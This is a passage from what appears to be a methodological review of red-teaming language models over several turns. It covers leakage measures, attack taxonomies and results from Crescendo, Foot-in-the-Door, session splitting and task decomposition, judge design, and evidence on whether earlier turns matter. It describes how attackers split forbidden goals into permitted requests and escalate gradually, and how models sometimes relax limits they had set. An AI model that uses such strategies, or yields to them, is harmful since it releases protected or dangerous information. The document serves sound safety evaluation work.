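The researchers chose multiple-choice questions because a model's belief is easy to read when there are only four options. But how much a partial answer reveals then depends on how the wrong options are written. Suppose a tester shows the visitor four complete recipe cards and asks which is the bakery's. The visitor starts with a 1 in 4 chance of guessing correctly, instead of 1 in 960. If each card marks a different pair of settings as important, the assistant's explanation identifies the right card, and the comparison leaks the full 2 bits. If all four cards mark the same pair, it leaks nothing. In the open version of the puzzle, the same explanation leaked 0.06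 bits.

Test-takers can sometimes find the correct option in a multiple-choice test without the necessary knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, describes models choosing the "odd one out" or working out the question from the options. This also affects WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the biology answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 items, almost a third of the set. On such items, an attacker starts with a high belief in the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the subject. This leaves less room for leakage, so the test may understate what the larger model's answers would give to someone who had no options to choose from.

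The answers may also not be very dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that experts didn't regard the WMDP questions and answers as explicitly dangerous knowledge. Brown and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions they were given without refusing. The information is not really prohibited for models like these, so an attacker would not need to split up the question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that scores on the chemistry questions don't directly establish a difference in the ability to cause harm, and that the test doesn't check whether a model can use its knowledge in a task with several steps.

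Knowing the right answer may not be enough in practice either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on real laboratory tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of the tasks.

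### Where the attacker starts

The formula requires a starting belief, which a tester can rarely observe. In the 2024 experiment the attacker was a model, so the researchers could read its probabilities directly. These vary from model to model, and Glukhov and colleagues point out that this makes attackers difficult to compare. With a human attacker, the tester would have to ask, but few people can say whether they consider a recipe a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million possibility.

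The formula is sensitive to this distinction. An attacker whose belief rises from one in a thousand to 90% has gained 8.8 bits. If the true starting point was one in a hundred thousand, the gain is 14.8 bits. The attacker is equally dangerous in both cases, and the difference in bits comes entirely from a starting belief that nobody can estimate well.

Starting beliefs can also be wrong, which makes measures based on general uncertainty unreliable. In an example that Soares and colleagues discuss, an attacker is 7/8 sure of one possibility and gives 1/16 to each of two others. A reply then rules out the likeliest one. The attacker's uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the usual calculation gives a negative leakage, even though the attacker has dropped a false belief. Glukhov and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it only follows belief in the correct answer, which rises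 from 1/16 to 1/2, a leakage of 1.5 bits. Soares and colleagues' more general solution is to separate what the attacker believes, which determines what the attacker does, from the best available knowledge of the truth, which determines whether those actions succeed.

A tester can avoid relying on beliefs by measuring what comparable people achieve without the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with ordinary internet access scored about 5% on a set of biology tests, while novices with language models scored over 17%. The first score is a measured starting point for an average novice, though not for any particular attacker. The difference between the scores reflects everything the models contributed, so a tester can't use it to work out how much any one reply helped.

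### Later measures

Brown and colleagues use a weak model in place of the novices. They calculate misuse uplift by taking the share of tasks an attacker completes with a strong model's help and subtracting the share the weak model completes alone. Because uplift is a difference, not a ratio, it is almost the same whether the weak model succeeds once in a thousand tries or once in a hundred thousand. To leave room for uplift, they kept only questions that their weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. Their 50 biology questions are still multiple choice, and the measure depends only on whether the final answer is right. A conversation that stopped after the comparison would therefore show no uplift unless it changed that answer.

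Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped the answer options in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, which defines composed risk as the probability that someone can combine a model's separately permitted answers into a prohibited result. For each of 600 harmful goals, one fixed model wrote five questions and combined the answers, so only the model that answered changed. Four language models then judged which of two combined answers would help more in practice. Within two families of models, the answers of larger models were often more useful for the harmful goals. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but remained competitive in the comparisons because a partial refusal can still contain useful fragments. This method suits open-ended goals, but it only ranks the combined answers and doesn't measure how much either one revealed. It also relies on the judges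 recognising usefulness.

The privacy study *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures what an observer can infer from the sequence of web searches an AI agent makes while working with a company's private documents. It distinguishes three levels of inference: the observer may be able to work out what the agent is researching, answer a private question when given it, or state a private fact without prompting. The researchers note that giving the observer the question slightly overestimates the leak, because the question points to connections the observer might have missed. A multiple-choice test overestimates it more, since the options also include the answer. A visitor who could say unprompted that the crust depends on proving time and steam would have shown more than one who could only pick the right pair from a list.

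Fairoze and colleagues avoid the problem of starting beliefs by choosing the secrets at random. Their measure, channel entropy, is the number of bits of uncertainty about the secret that remain after an attacker has read the model's replies. For a two-digit number, it starts at 6.64 bits. In the best case for the attacker, it fell to 2.06 bits with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who interprets the same replies better might be left with less uncertainty.

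The bakery puzzle could become a real test in the same way. A tester would draw a new card at random for each run, give it to the assistant, and, after each reply, ask the attacker to assign a probability to every pair and every value. The starting belief would be 1/960 by design, and the tester could see how much of the 9.91 bits each answer supplied. Realistic goals don't come with a list of 960 equally likely answers, so a tester still has to rely on a judge or a measured baseline for those.

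## How red teams model and test a sequence

A tester who draws a random recipe card for each run knows exactly what the visitor starts with, but still has to choose who plays the visitor, how many questions the visitor may ask, and who decides whether the attack worked. A red team (people or programs authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) makes these choices in every test, and they can affect the reported success rate as much as the attack itself does.

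### One loop for every attack

In their review of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues describe all of them with the same loop. For a single conversation, each turn *t* has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a strategy: σ<sub>*t*</sub> ~ μ(σ<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)
2. The attacker writes a question: *q*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ π(*T*, *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, σ<sub>*t*</sub>)
3. The target model replies: *r*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ *V*(*q*<sub>*t*</sub>, *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)
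4. A judge scores the result: *s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *J*(Ω(*H*<sub>*t*</sub>), *T*)

*T* is the attacker's goal, and *H* is the history of questions and replies so far. *H* begins with whatever the operator placed before the conversation, such as the owner's instruction to keep the recipe secret. The sign ~ means a step can involve chance. Ω selects the text that the judge scores. The attack succeeds at the first turn whose score reaches a threshold τ and fails if none does within *N* turns.

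Suppose the visitor wants the correct values of the two settings that matter. The judge gives one point for each correct value, the threshold is two points, and the limit is four turns. At turn 1, the visitor asks for the recipe, the assistant declines, and the score is 0. At turn 2, the visitor changes strategy and asks why the house loaf has a better crust than the plain one. The assistant names proving time and steam, but the score stays at 0 because the reply contains no values.

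At turn 3 the visitor asks for both values. The assistant gives the proving time but withholds the steam setting, for a score of 1. At turn 4 the visitor asks only for the steam setting, and the assistant gives it. If Ω collects all the assistant's replies, the score is 2 and the attack has succeeded. If Ω returns only the latest reply, as it does in the simplest tests, the score is 1 at both turns and the tester records a failed attack.

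In each round of the loop, the attacker reads the history before writing the next question (the information route), and the model reads it before replying (the context route).

The comparison gets no points under this scoring because the judge scores only text, as in the definition of a security adversary. A tester who also wants to know what the visitor has learned can measure leakage after each turn.

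Li and colleagues keep the judge separate from any safeguard in the live service. The judge has the goal the tester wrote down, while a filter on the bakery's website has to infer the goal from the messages it can see.

### Four ways to organise an attack

The review's four groups of attacks differ in which part of the loop the attacker uses to pursue the goal. In dialogue escalation, the attacker uses the content of the questions. Some attackers get the model to agree to small requests before making larger ones, and others change the setting in which the model reads the final request. Dialogue escalation also includes task decomposition.

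In strategy refinement, the attacker improves the plan, σ. A plan may be a schedule fixed in advance, or it may come from an algorithm that learns from the model's replies or from another language model that reads each reply and reconsiders the plan. Li and colleagues built all three kinds on one attack system, with the same turn limit and number of retries. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 54% with a fixed plan to 64% with the learning algorithm and 82% with the planning model. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, it rose from 27% to 34% and then 47%. Each successive planner also had more planning resources, so we can't attribute the whole gain to reading the replies.

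Trajectory branching uses several conversations with the same goal and passes information between them. A bakery visitor might open three chats, find the one where the assistant talks most freely, and continue there. Three independent attempts don't count, because nothing learned in one chat guides the others.

In session splitting, the attacker divides the goal itself across sessions. The visitor could learn the two important settings in one session, ask for the proving time in a second and the steam setting in a third, then write down the recipe at home, so that no single session contains all of it.

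An attack can belong to more than one group, and classifying it takes some judgement. Two reviewers initially agreed on how to classify 40 of the 45 methods. Most of their disagreements were about whether an attacker had changed plans during the attack or prepared the changes beforehand, and whether several branches were coordinated.

Within one session, the bakery visitor's two requests are task decomposition. They can also involve strategy refinement, since the second question depends on the first answer. If the visitor makes the completion request in a new session, the same two questions become session splitting. The questions alone therefore don't determine which of the four groups the pair belongs to, so a tester has to specify the setting too.

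The experimental evidence is also uneven, because Li and colleagues tested only dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. They found no versions of the other two that would let them change one component at a time. Their results are more relevant to attacks within a single conversation than to those that resume in a later one.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Researchers usually publish an attack as a complete package, with its own turn limit, retry rules and judge. If one package succeeds more often than another, the reason could be a better method, more attempts or a more lenient judge. To separate these explanations, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divided five published attacks (Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and X-Teaming) into interchangeable components.

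There are five components. A strategy sets the general direction of the conversation, and a prompt generator writes the messages. A refinement step rewrites a message that has failed. Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop, and an evaluation function judges the replies. With this separation, the researchers could replace one component without changing the others.

They ran the attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. First they used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges per request. Then they limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o.

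| Attack | Original settings | Same small budget | Original budget, three judges agree | Small budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

Chain of Attack came first and Crescendo fourth with their original settings, but Crescendo came first and Chain of Attack third with the small budget and three judges. The change was larger on GPT-5, where Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 11.3%.

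ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes under the tighter budget, which didn't let it start again. Crescendo's small rise under that budget could be due to chance, given a sample of 159 requests. Foot-in-the-Door barely needed the extra attempts, but it lost most of its successes when two more judges had to confirm them. Requiring agreement can only lower a score, but Foot-in-the-Door fell by 69 percentage points, compared with 9 for Crescendo.

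Zhang and colleagues held the budget and judges fixed, then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time. Changing the prompt generator made the largest difference, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that did best under the strict conditions, generate each message from the conversation so far. The other three generate their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. This fits the idea that basing each question on the last answer helps an attacker, though the generators also differ in other ways.

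To check these findings, the researchers recombined the strongest components into a new attack. It did better than both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 models, all except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its success rate ranged from 18% on Haiku to 99% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues caution that such rates aren't absolute measures of safety, since they depend on the test requests, the judges and the budget.

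None of the components corresponds to a comparison question, but the same method would work for one. A tester would keep the attacker, target, judge and budget the same and change only the first exchange.

### Controls for comparison then completion

In the full sequence, the visitor asks the comparison question, the assistant explains the crust, and the visitor then asks for the two values. Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for the result.

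| Control | What the tester does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completion only | Someone who hasn't seen the explanation asks for the values of whichever settings matter, in a new session | The assistant would have given the values anyway |
| Unrelated first question | The visitor begins by asking about opening hours | Any polite opening, or simply a longer conversation, would have helped |
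| Explanation removed | The tester cuts the assistant's first answer down to the verdict that the house loaf has the better crust | Asking for a comparison was enough, whatever the answer contained |
| New session | The visitor reads the explanation, then asks for the values in an empty session | The earlier conversation made no difference once the visitor knew the facts |
| Equal query budgets | Every version of the test gets the same number of messages | The attacker merely had more tries |
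| Benign users | A customer asks the same two questions about the plain loaf, whose recipe is on the bag | The assistant protects the secret only by refusing everyone |

A last request that mentions "the two settings you named" makes no sense after a question about opening hours. To study how the conversation affects the model, the tester should therefore use the same self-contained request throughout, such as one for the house loaf's proving time and steam setting. In the completion-only control, however, the person asking doesn't know these names. To measure how much the comparison helps an attacker, the tester should have each attacker write the last request from what they have learned. These are separate experiments, and a single success rate can't measure both effects.

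An opening question about business hours also changes the subject, so if the full sequence does better, that might be only because the conversation was already about bread. A second version could open by asking how to store a loaf, which stays on the subject without comparing anything.

In the third control, the tester edits the assistant's first answer to decide which runs contain an explanation of the crust. Sorting unedited conversations by whether the assistant explained the crust or gave only a verdict would be misleading. An assistant that happens to give a detailed first answer may give a detailed second answer for the same reason, and the tester would wrongly attribute the second to the explanation in the first. After editing, the tester should check that the edited answer leaves out the important facts.

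Giving each method the same number of messages, rather than the same number of attempts, can change the conclusion. Suppose the completion request works 10% of the time alone and 20% of the time after a comparison. The sequence is twice as likely to succeed per attempt, but each attempt takes two messages. With ten messages, the visitor can try the sequence five times or the single request ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%, for the sequence and 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, for the single request. The comparison changes the model's behaviour but gives this visitor almost no advantage. A tester should therefore report success both per attempt and per message.

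Li and colleagues used retries as a related control, called persistence, which made the conversation about as long as one with a planned build-up. This control separates the effect of sending more messages from the effect of their content.

A tester needs about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 20% success rate from a 35% one at the usual 5% significance level. Where possible, the tester should use the same set of random recipe cards for every version, so that none gets easier secrets.

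Developers already measure unnecessary refusals, but mostly one message at a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The model refused none of the harmless test requests through the programming interface and 0.34% on claude.ai. Those were single requests, so the figures don't measure whether the model would refuse an apprentice baker's harmless second question after a comparison.

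### What the judge should read

A judge that reads only the last answer can miss a successful attack when the assistant gives the two values in separate replies, as at turn 4. It can also miss one when the last reply is "four, then seven" and the visitor already knows which settings the numbers belong to. An attack may have succeeded even if the last reply is a refusal because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model can refuse the final request after giving useful information earlier.

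A judge that sees the whole conversation might make a different mistake and count correct facts that the visitor supplied, perhaps by guessing, as disclosures by the assistant. If the visitor asks whether the steam setting is seven and the assistant refuses to say, the number is in the conversation but the assistant hasn't confirmed it. The judge should first list the facts the assistant added or confirmed, then decide whether those facts together meet the goal.

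Even in a single reply, tone is a poor guide to content. An assistant might say, "Don't tell the owner, but the real secret is love," which sounds like a leak but is useless to a competitor. A dull sentence about oven maintenance could be very useful if it includes the steam setting. Subject matter can also mislead a judge, since a reply can discuss the right topic without answering the question.

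*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives examples from real tests. When asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, a model wrote a warning to parents. A simple program that looks for standard refusal phrases found none and recorded a successful attack. In another case, a model asked for help misusing hacked devices gave advice for people whose own cryptocurrency wallet had been hacked. A language model acting as judge accepted this as an answer, although it was closer to the opposite of what was requested.

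### Working backwards from the answer

Davis and colleagues propose a judge that works backward from the reply. A language model, given only the reply, writes the request that the reply would answer, leaving out anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. If nothing remains, the attack has failed. Otherwise, in another query, the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. For each decoy, the model separately compares the decoy and the reconstructed request with the original and chooses the one that asks for the same thing. It can also choose neither, which counts against the reconstruction. The attack succeeds if the model chooses the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

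In the bakery example, the original request might be for the house loaf's proving time and steam setting. If the assistant talks about the founder's grandmother instead, the reconstructed request is for the history of the bakery. If it replies that proving time and steam produce the crust, the reconstructed request is for the names of the important settings. Neither matches the original request, so the judge records a failure in both cases. Those verdicts are right for that request, but the second reply still tells the visitor which settings to ask about later.

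The researchers compared this method with two other ways of using a language model as a judge, a plain yes-or-no question and the existing StrongREJECT scoring guide. They measured average error against human labels on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement). On replies from HarmBench, the new method's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the yes-or-no question and 0.41 for StrongREJECT. The new method was especially good at recognising refusals, with an average error of at most 0.012 on each of three kinds of refusal.

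It was much worse on replies that did help the attacker, with an average error of 0.43 on substantive answers and 0.52 on incomplete ones. The other two judges did worse still on incomplete answers, at 0.58 and 0.67. The answer to a comparison is usually incomplete by design, so a tester who used one of these judges on the first reply would often miss the kind of help the test is meant to find.

There is also a formula for how far the measured rate could be from the true one. Let *q* be the share of comparisons the reconstruction wins on average. A correct reconstruction wins with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and an incorrect one with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> is larger. The share of replies from which the method recovers the original request is then

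*r* = (*q* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

Some successful replies don't reveal the request, and some failed replies do. If α is the largest possible rate of the first kind of error and β of the second, the true success rate φ satisfies

(*r* − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ *r* / (1 − α)

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.01, close to what the researchers measured for substantive answers and refusals. If the method recovers the request from 30% of replies, the true success rate is between about 29% and 50%. The true rate could therefore be up to 20 points above the measured rate but only about one point below it, so the method is more likely to understate an attack's success than to exaggerate it.

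The choice of judge model mattered at least as much as the method. With the yes-or-no question, the reported success rate of one attack was 6% with Qwen, 10% with Ministral and 88% with Gemma. The new method narrowed the range to 36–48%. Davis and colleagues attribute the 82-point difference to changing only the judge. But they reran the attack for each judge, and the judge model also gave feedback during the attack, so the attacks weren't identical and part of the difference could come from the feedback.

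All three judges were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the tests covered only single final replies. Whether the method would work on whole conversations is still unknown. When a secret has a definite answer, such as the bakery's two settings, a tester can avoid much of the problem by checking the values against the card.

### Human red teams

People were finding weaknesses over several turns before automated attackers became good at it. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 prompts, about 5.4 each. Experienced red teamers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, used an ordinary chat window to attack four defences. They couldn't see inside the model or edit its earlier replies.

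In the main test, each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request and rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful. Partial success meant that the model had answered only some parts of the request. A second red teamer then started from scratch. Another person reviewed each attempt rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer could try. GPT-4o made a final check.

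On one defence, the human attackers succeeded with 70.4% of the requests. On the other three, their success rate was about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Over 90% of the human attackers' successes in this test took more than one turn. The researchers advise caution with the comparison because the humans could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks they ran were limited to a single turn. The defences were also built on Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards, and had no additional filters.

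Starting again kept the attempts independent, which was sensible for estimating how often an attack succeeds. But the second person never saw the partial answers the first had obtained, so the experiment can't show how much a partial answer would have helped. The public dataset can't show it either. It includes the attackers' questions but usually not what they had just been told, because the researchers removed the model's replies before release.

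### What developers report in 2026

Developers now use language models to play most of the attackers. For the multi-turn tests in its September system card, Anthropic had policy experts describe a simulated user's personality, aims and tactics. An older Claude model then wrote the user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own scoring rules, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

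A new set of tests on covert influence campaigns has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. It counts partial help towards a harmful result as harmful, even if the model stops before completing the request. This rule comes closer to treating a scaffold as a failure than one that counts only a finished product. Anthropic also reported both borderline responses and failures for Claude Opus 5 in a multi-turn test on elections.

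In child safety tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests through the programming interface and behaved appropriately in 84% of conversations. With the standing instructions used on claude.ai, it behaved appropriately in 100% of conversations. The single requests and the conversations were different tests with different scoring, so the gap between 99.9% and 84% doesn't measure the effect of extra turns. Anthropic's reviewers did notice a weakness specific to long conversations, where the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

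OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. Rather than average results over conversations, OpenAI sets a budget of *n* attempts and passes the model only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. If a model withstood 99% of attempts and they were independent, it would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. Like Anthropic's conversation tests, OpenAI's tests left out the filters and monitoring that protect the public service.

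Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against an automated attacker in cybersecurity exercises. The attacker could call the protected model 400 times, learned when a safeguard had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program checked whether the attacker had achieved a concrete goal, so the results depended less on a judge's opinion. Against this attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

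Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, used an automated attacker to seek information through chat on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Trajectory Labs, another outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on cybersecurity tasks and never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

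In ten of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits individually. Six of these sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers succeeded only by using a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models to achieve comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1's partial answers added little. A completion-only control would test this by giving the second model the same tasks and the same number of attempts without any of Fable's answers.

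## Evidence on whether earlier turns matter

Attackers often get more out of a conversation than out of a single request, but this alone doesn't show that the earlier answers helped them. There are at least three possible explanations. The earlier turns may supply facts the attacker can use or text that makes the model more willing to continue (the information and context routes). A longer conversation may weaken refusals, whatever its topic. Or the attacker may have had more tries.

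These explanations make different predictions. Suppose the bakery visitor gets the two secret values with the tenth message. If the content of the earlier turns helped, replacing the first nine messages with questions about the weather should make success less likely. If the length of the conversation weakens refusals, nine questions about the weather should work as well as nine about bread, and ninety should work better. If the visitor only needed more tries, asking for the values once in each of ten new sessions should work as well.

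More than one explanation can be true, and the balance between them may differ from model to model.

### Repeating a request or building up to it

Li and colleagues compared three ways of pursuing the same 100 harmful goals. In the first, the attacker made one direct request. In the second, the attacker repeated the request after each refusal, with slightly different wording. The third, the Foot-in-the-Door attack, was a staged conversation that began with safe, related topics and gradually became more sensitive. The second and third each had a limit of ten turns. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a goal counted as achieved if any reply passed.

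| Target model | One direct request | Repeated requests | Staged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added 2 to 6 percentage points over the direct request, while staging added 39 to 62. The repeated and staged conversations were similar in length, so length alone probably does not explain the gap.

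However, the two kinds of conversation also left the model with different histories. An attacker repeats a request because the model has refused it, so the history fills with refusals, while a staged conversation fills it with cooperative answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that many multi-turn failures come from this accumulated history and not from any single message. They also observed that explicit refusals can reinforce later ones. Part of the gap in the table may therefore exist because repeating a request makes further refusals more likely.

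The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the information in the cooperative answers. Those answers could have helped because they contained useful facts, because they stayed on the right subject, or just because they weren't refusals. To test whether the facts mattered, a tester would need to compare two staged conversations with equally cooperative answers, where only one conversation included the facts.

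The choice of judge is another reason for caution. Foot-in-the-Door lost most of its successes when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Li and colleagues used a different judge, so their results may not show the same drop. But a staged conversation produces many partly helpful replies, and a lenient judge has to pass only one of them for the attack to count as a success. Repeated requests mostly produce refusals, which are easier to judge.

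Li and colleagues also tested the order of the earlier questions on seven older open models, keeping the number of turns the same. Questions that became steadily more sensitive did best on ChatGLM, Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Repeating mild questions did just as well on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a random order did just as well on Mistral. Steadily more sensitive questions had their largest advantage on Llama 3, with 82% against 46% and 48% for the two alternatives. On Qwen2, the figures were 100% against 96% and 94%, a difference of two or three questions out of 50. Neither length nor the number of turns can explain the result on Llama 3, but order clearly doesn't matter on every model.

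### The resampling objection

Resampling means sending the same request again to get a new reply, which may succeed where the first failed. A ten-turn attack that counts as successful if any one reply succeeds has had up to ten chances, and some of its success may come only from those extra chances. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on automated multi-turn attacks, argues that the fair comparison is a single-turn attacker with the same number of attempts.

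The repeated requests in Li and colleagues' experiment do not fully answer this objection, because they were all made in one conversation, with the earlier refusals still in the context. Up to ten retries achieved little there, but ten attempts in ten new sessions might have done better.

The earlier formula for independent attempts gives an upper limit on how often at least one of ten direct attempts would succeed. If *p* is the direct success rate in the table, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> is 98% for Llama 3, over 99% for DeepSeek-V3, 72% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.3 70B. The staged conversations reached 96%, 82%, 71% and 44%, respectively. Only Llama 3.3 70B exceeded the calculated figure, and with 100 goals a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

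These figures are upper limits because they assume that all goals are equally difficult. If GPT-4o always complied with the same 12 goals and always refused the other 88, ten new sessions would still succeed on only 12%. The true figure for GPT-4o lies between 12% and 72%, probably well below 72%, since models refuse some requests much more firmly than others. Li and colleagues' results don't narrow this range, so they can't rule out that resampling explains a good part of the advantage.

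The amount of searching matters for some attacks. On all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker did much worse under the tighter search budget, while Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door held fairly steady. A large search budget therefore doesn't explain the success of the last two, although ten exchanges still give an attack ten chances to succeed.

Looking at each turn separately answers the objection better. If an attacker only benefits from more tries, the chance of an unsafe reply should be the same at every turn. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the share of safe replies at each turn for three open models and two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of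 sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

The share of safe replies could fall even if a model's chance of giving its first unsafe reply were the same at every turn, provided it kept giving unsafe replies after that. Gemma 4's first reply to one of the requests was safe 85% of the time. If it had the same chance of staying safe at each turn and never recovered after an unsafe reply, 0.85<sup>6</sup>, or 38%, of its sixth replies would be safe, which is what Salmani and Lewis found. But in four of the six combinations of model and request, all the first replies were safe. A constant chance would then predict few unsafe replies later, yet the share of safe replies fell to between 43% and 61%. And if a model does keep giving unsafe replies after its first one, its earlier replies still matter.

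So more tries can't fully explain the result. The other causes are less clear, because repetition, length, the user's messages and the model's own answers all built up together. It is also unclear why persistence worked so much better than in Li and colleagues' experiment. The simulated user could change its approach, which may have helped, and the safety classifier could mark a reply as unsafe even if it didn't achieve the original goal.

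### Does length weaken refusals?

The simplest way to test the effect of length is to add text unrelated to the request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. They gave the agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, including random tokens, passages from fiction, and encyclopedia articles.

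The results varied by model. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, and GPT-5 continued to refuse most harmful tasks. Long inputs also made some agents worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that some of the additional refusals had nothing to do with safety training. These results don't fit a general rule that longer inputs weaken refusals, though the rule may hold for particular models. The inputs were also far longer than a ten-turn chat.

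Medical conversations also provide evidence that refusals don't weaken steadily as a conversation gets longer. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of users who say they intend to treat themselves, 26.4% of first replies contained unsafe guidance. This rose to 63.0% at the second turn but fell to 53.1% at the third, where a steady weakening would have produced the highest figure. The user's messages changed from turn to turn, and those changes seem to have mattered more than the conversation's length.

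Length may matter more for filters. *LongGuard* (2026) tested guard models on inputs of different lengths. When researchers surrounded unsafe text with harmless text, the share the guards caught fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at about 32,000. When they repeated the unsafe text to fill the same space, the guards still caught about two thirds, so most of the loss came from dilution, not from length itself. A long, mostly harmless conversation could therefore get past a filter without making the model behind it any more willing to answer.

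### Replaying only the last requests

Wei and colleagues started with attacks that had already succeeded and asked how much of each conversation was still necessary. They deleted the earliest requests and sent the remaining ones again, word for word, in a new session, where the target model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of most recent requests that recovers the original result:

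*H* = the smallest *k* for which *v*<sub>*k*</sub> ≥ *v* − ε

Here *v* is the attack's original score, *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is the score after replaying only the last *k* requests, and ε is the largest drop the researchers allow. Dividing *H* by the number of requests in the original attack makes short and long attacks comparable. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed every request.

The researchers applied this to two automated attacks, X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B and TROJail against Llama 3.1 8B, each limited to five turns. For attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger run of X-Teaming, 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, so on average about two and a half of the five requests were enough.

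The two-turn attacks are the closest in form to a comparison followed by a completion request. Their average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5, if the last request is enough, or 1, if it needs both. Let *x* be the share that needed only the last request. Then

average ratio = 0.5*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 − 0.5*x*

so *x* = 2(1 − average ratio). This gives 2 × 0.27 = 54% for X-Teaming and 2 × 0.32 = 64% for TROJail.

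In these cases the model produced the harmful reply without the first exchange in its input, so the context route can't explain it. The information route remains possible, since the attacker wrote the last request after reading the first reply and may have included information from that reply. The bakery visitor does this by naming the two settings in a new session.

Wei and colleagues make the same distinction between recovering an attack and discovering it. But a last request that works alone doesn't prove the information route either. It might use nothing from the earlier replies and just be a well-worded request that the attacker could have sent at the start, if it had thought of it. Telling these cases apart would require checking whether the last request uses facts that the model supplied.

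Chance can also make the measured horizon too short. The researchers replay progressively longer endings of the attack and take the shortest one that works, so one lucky reply to the last request is enough to make all the earlier turns look unnecessary. If no replay works, including a replay of the whole attack, the horizon is undefined.

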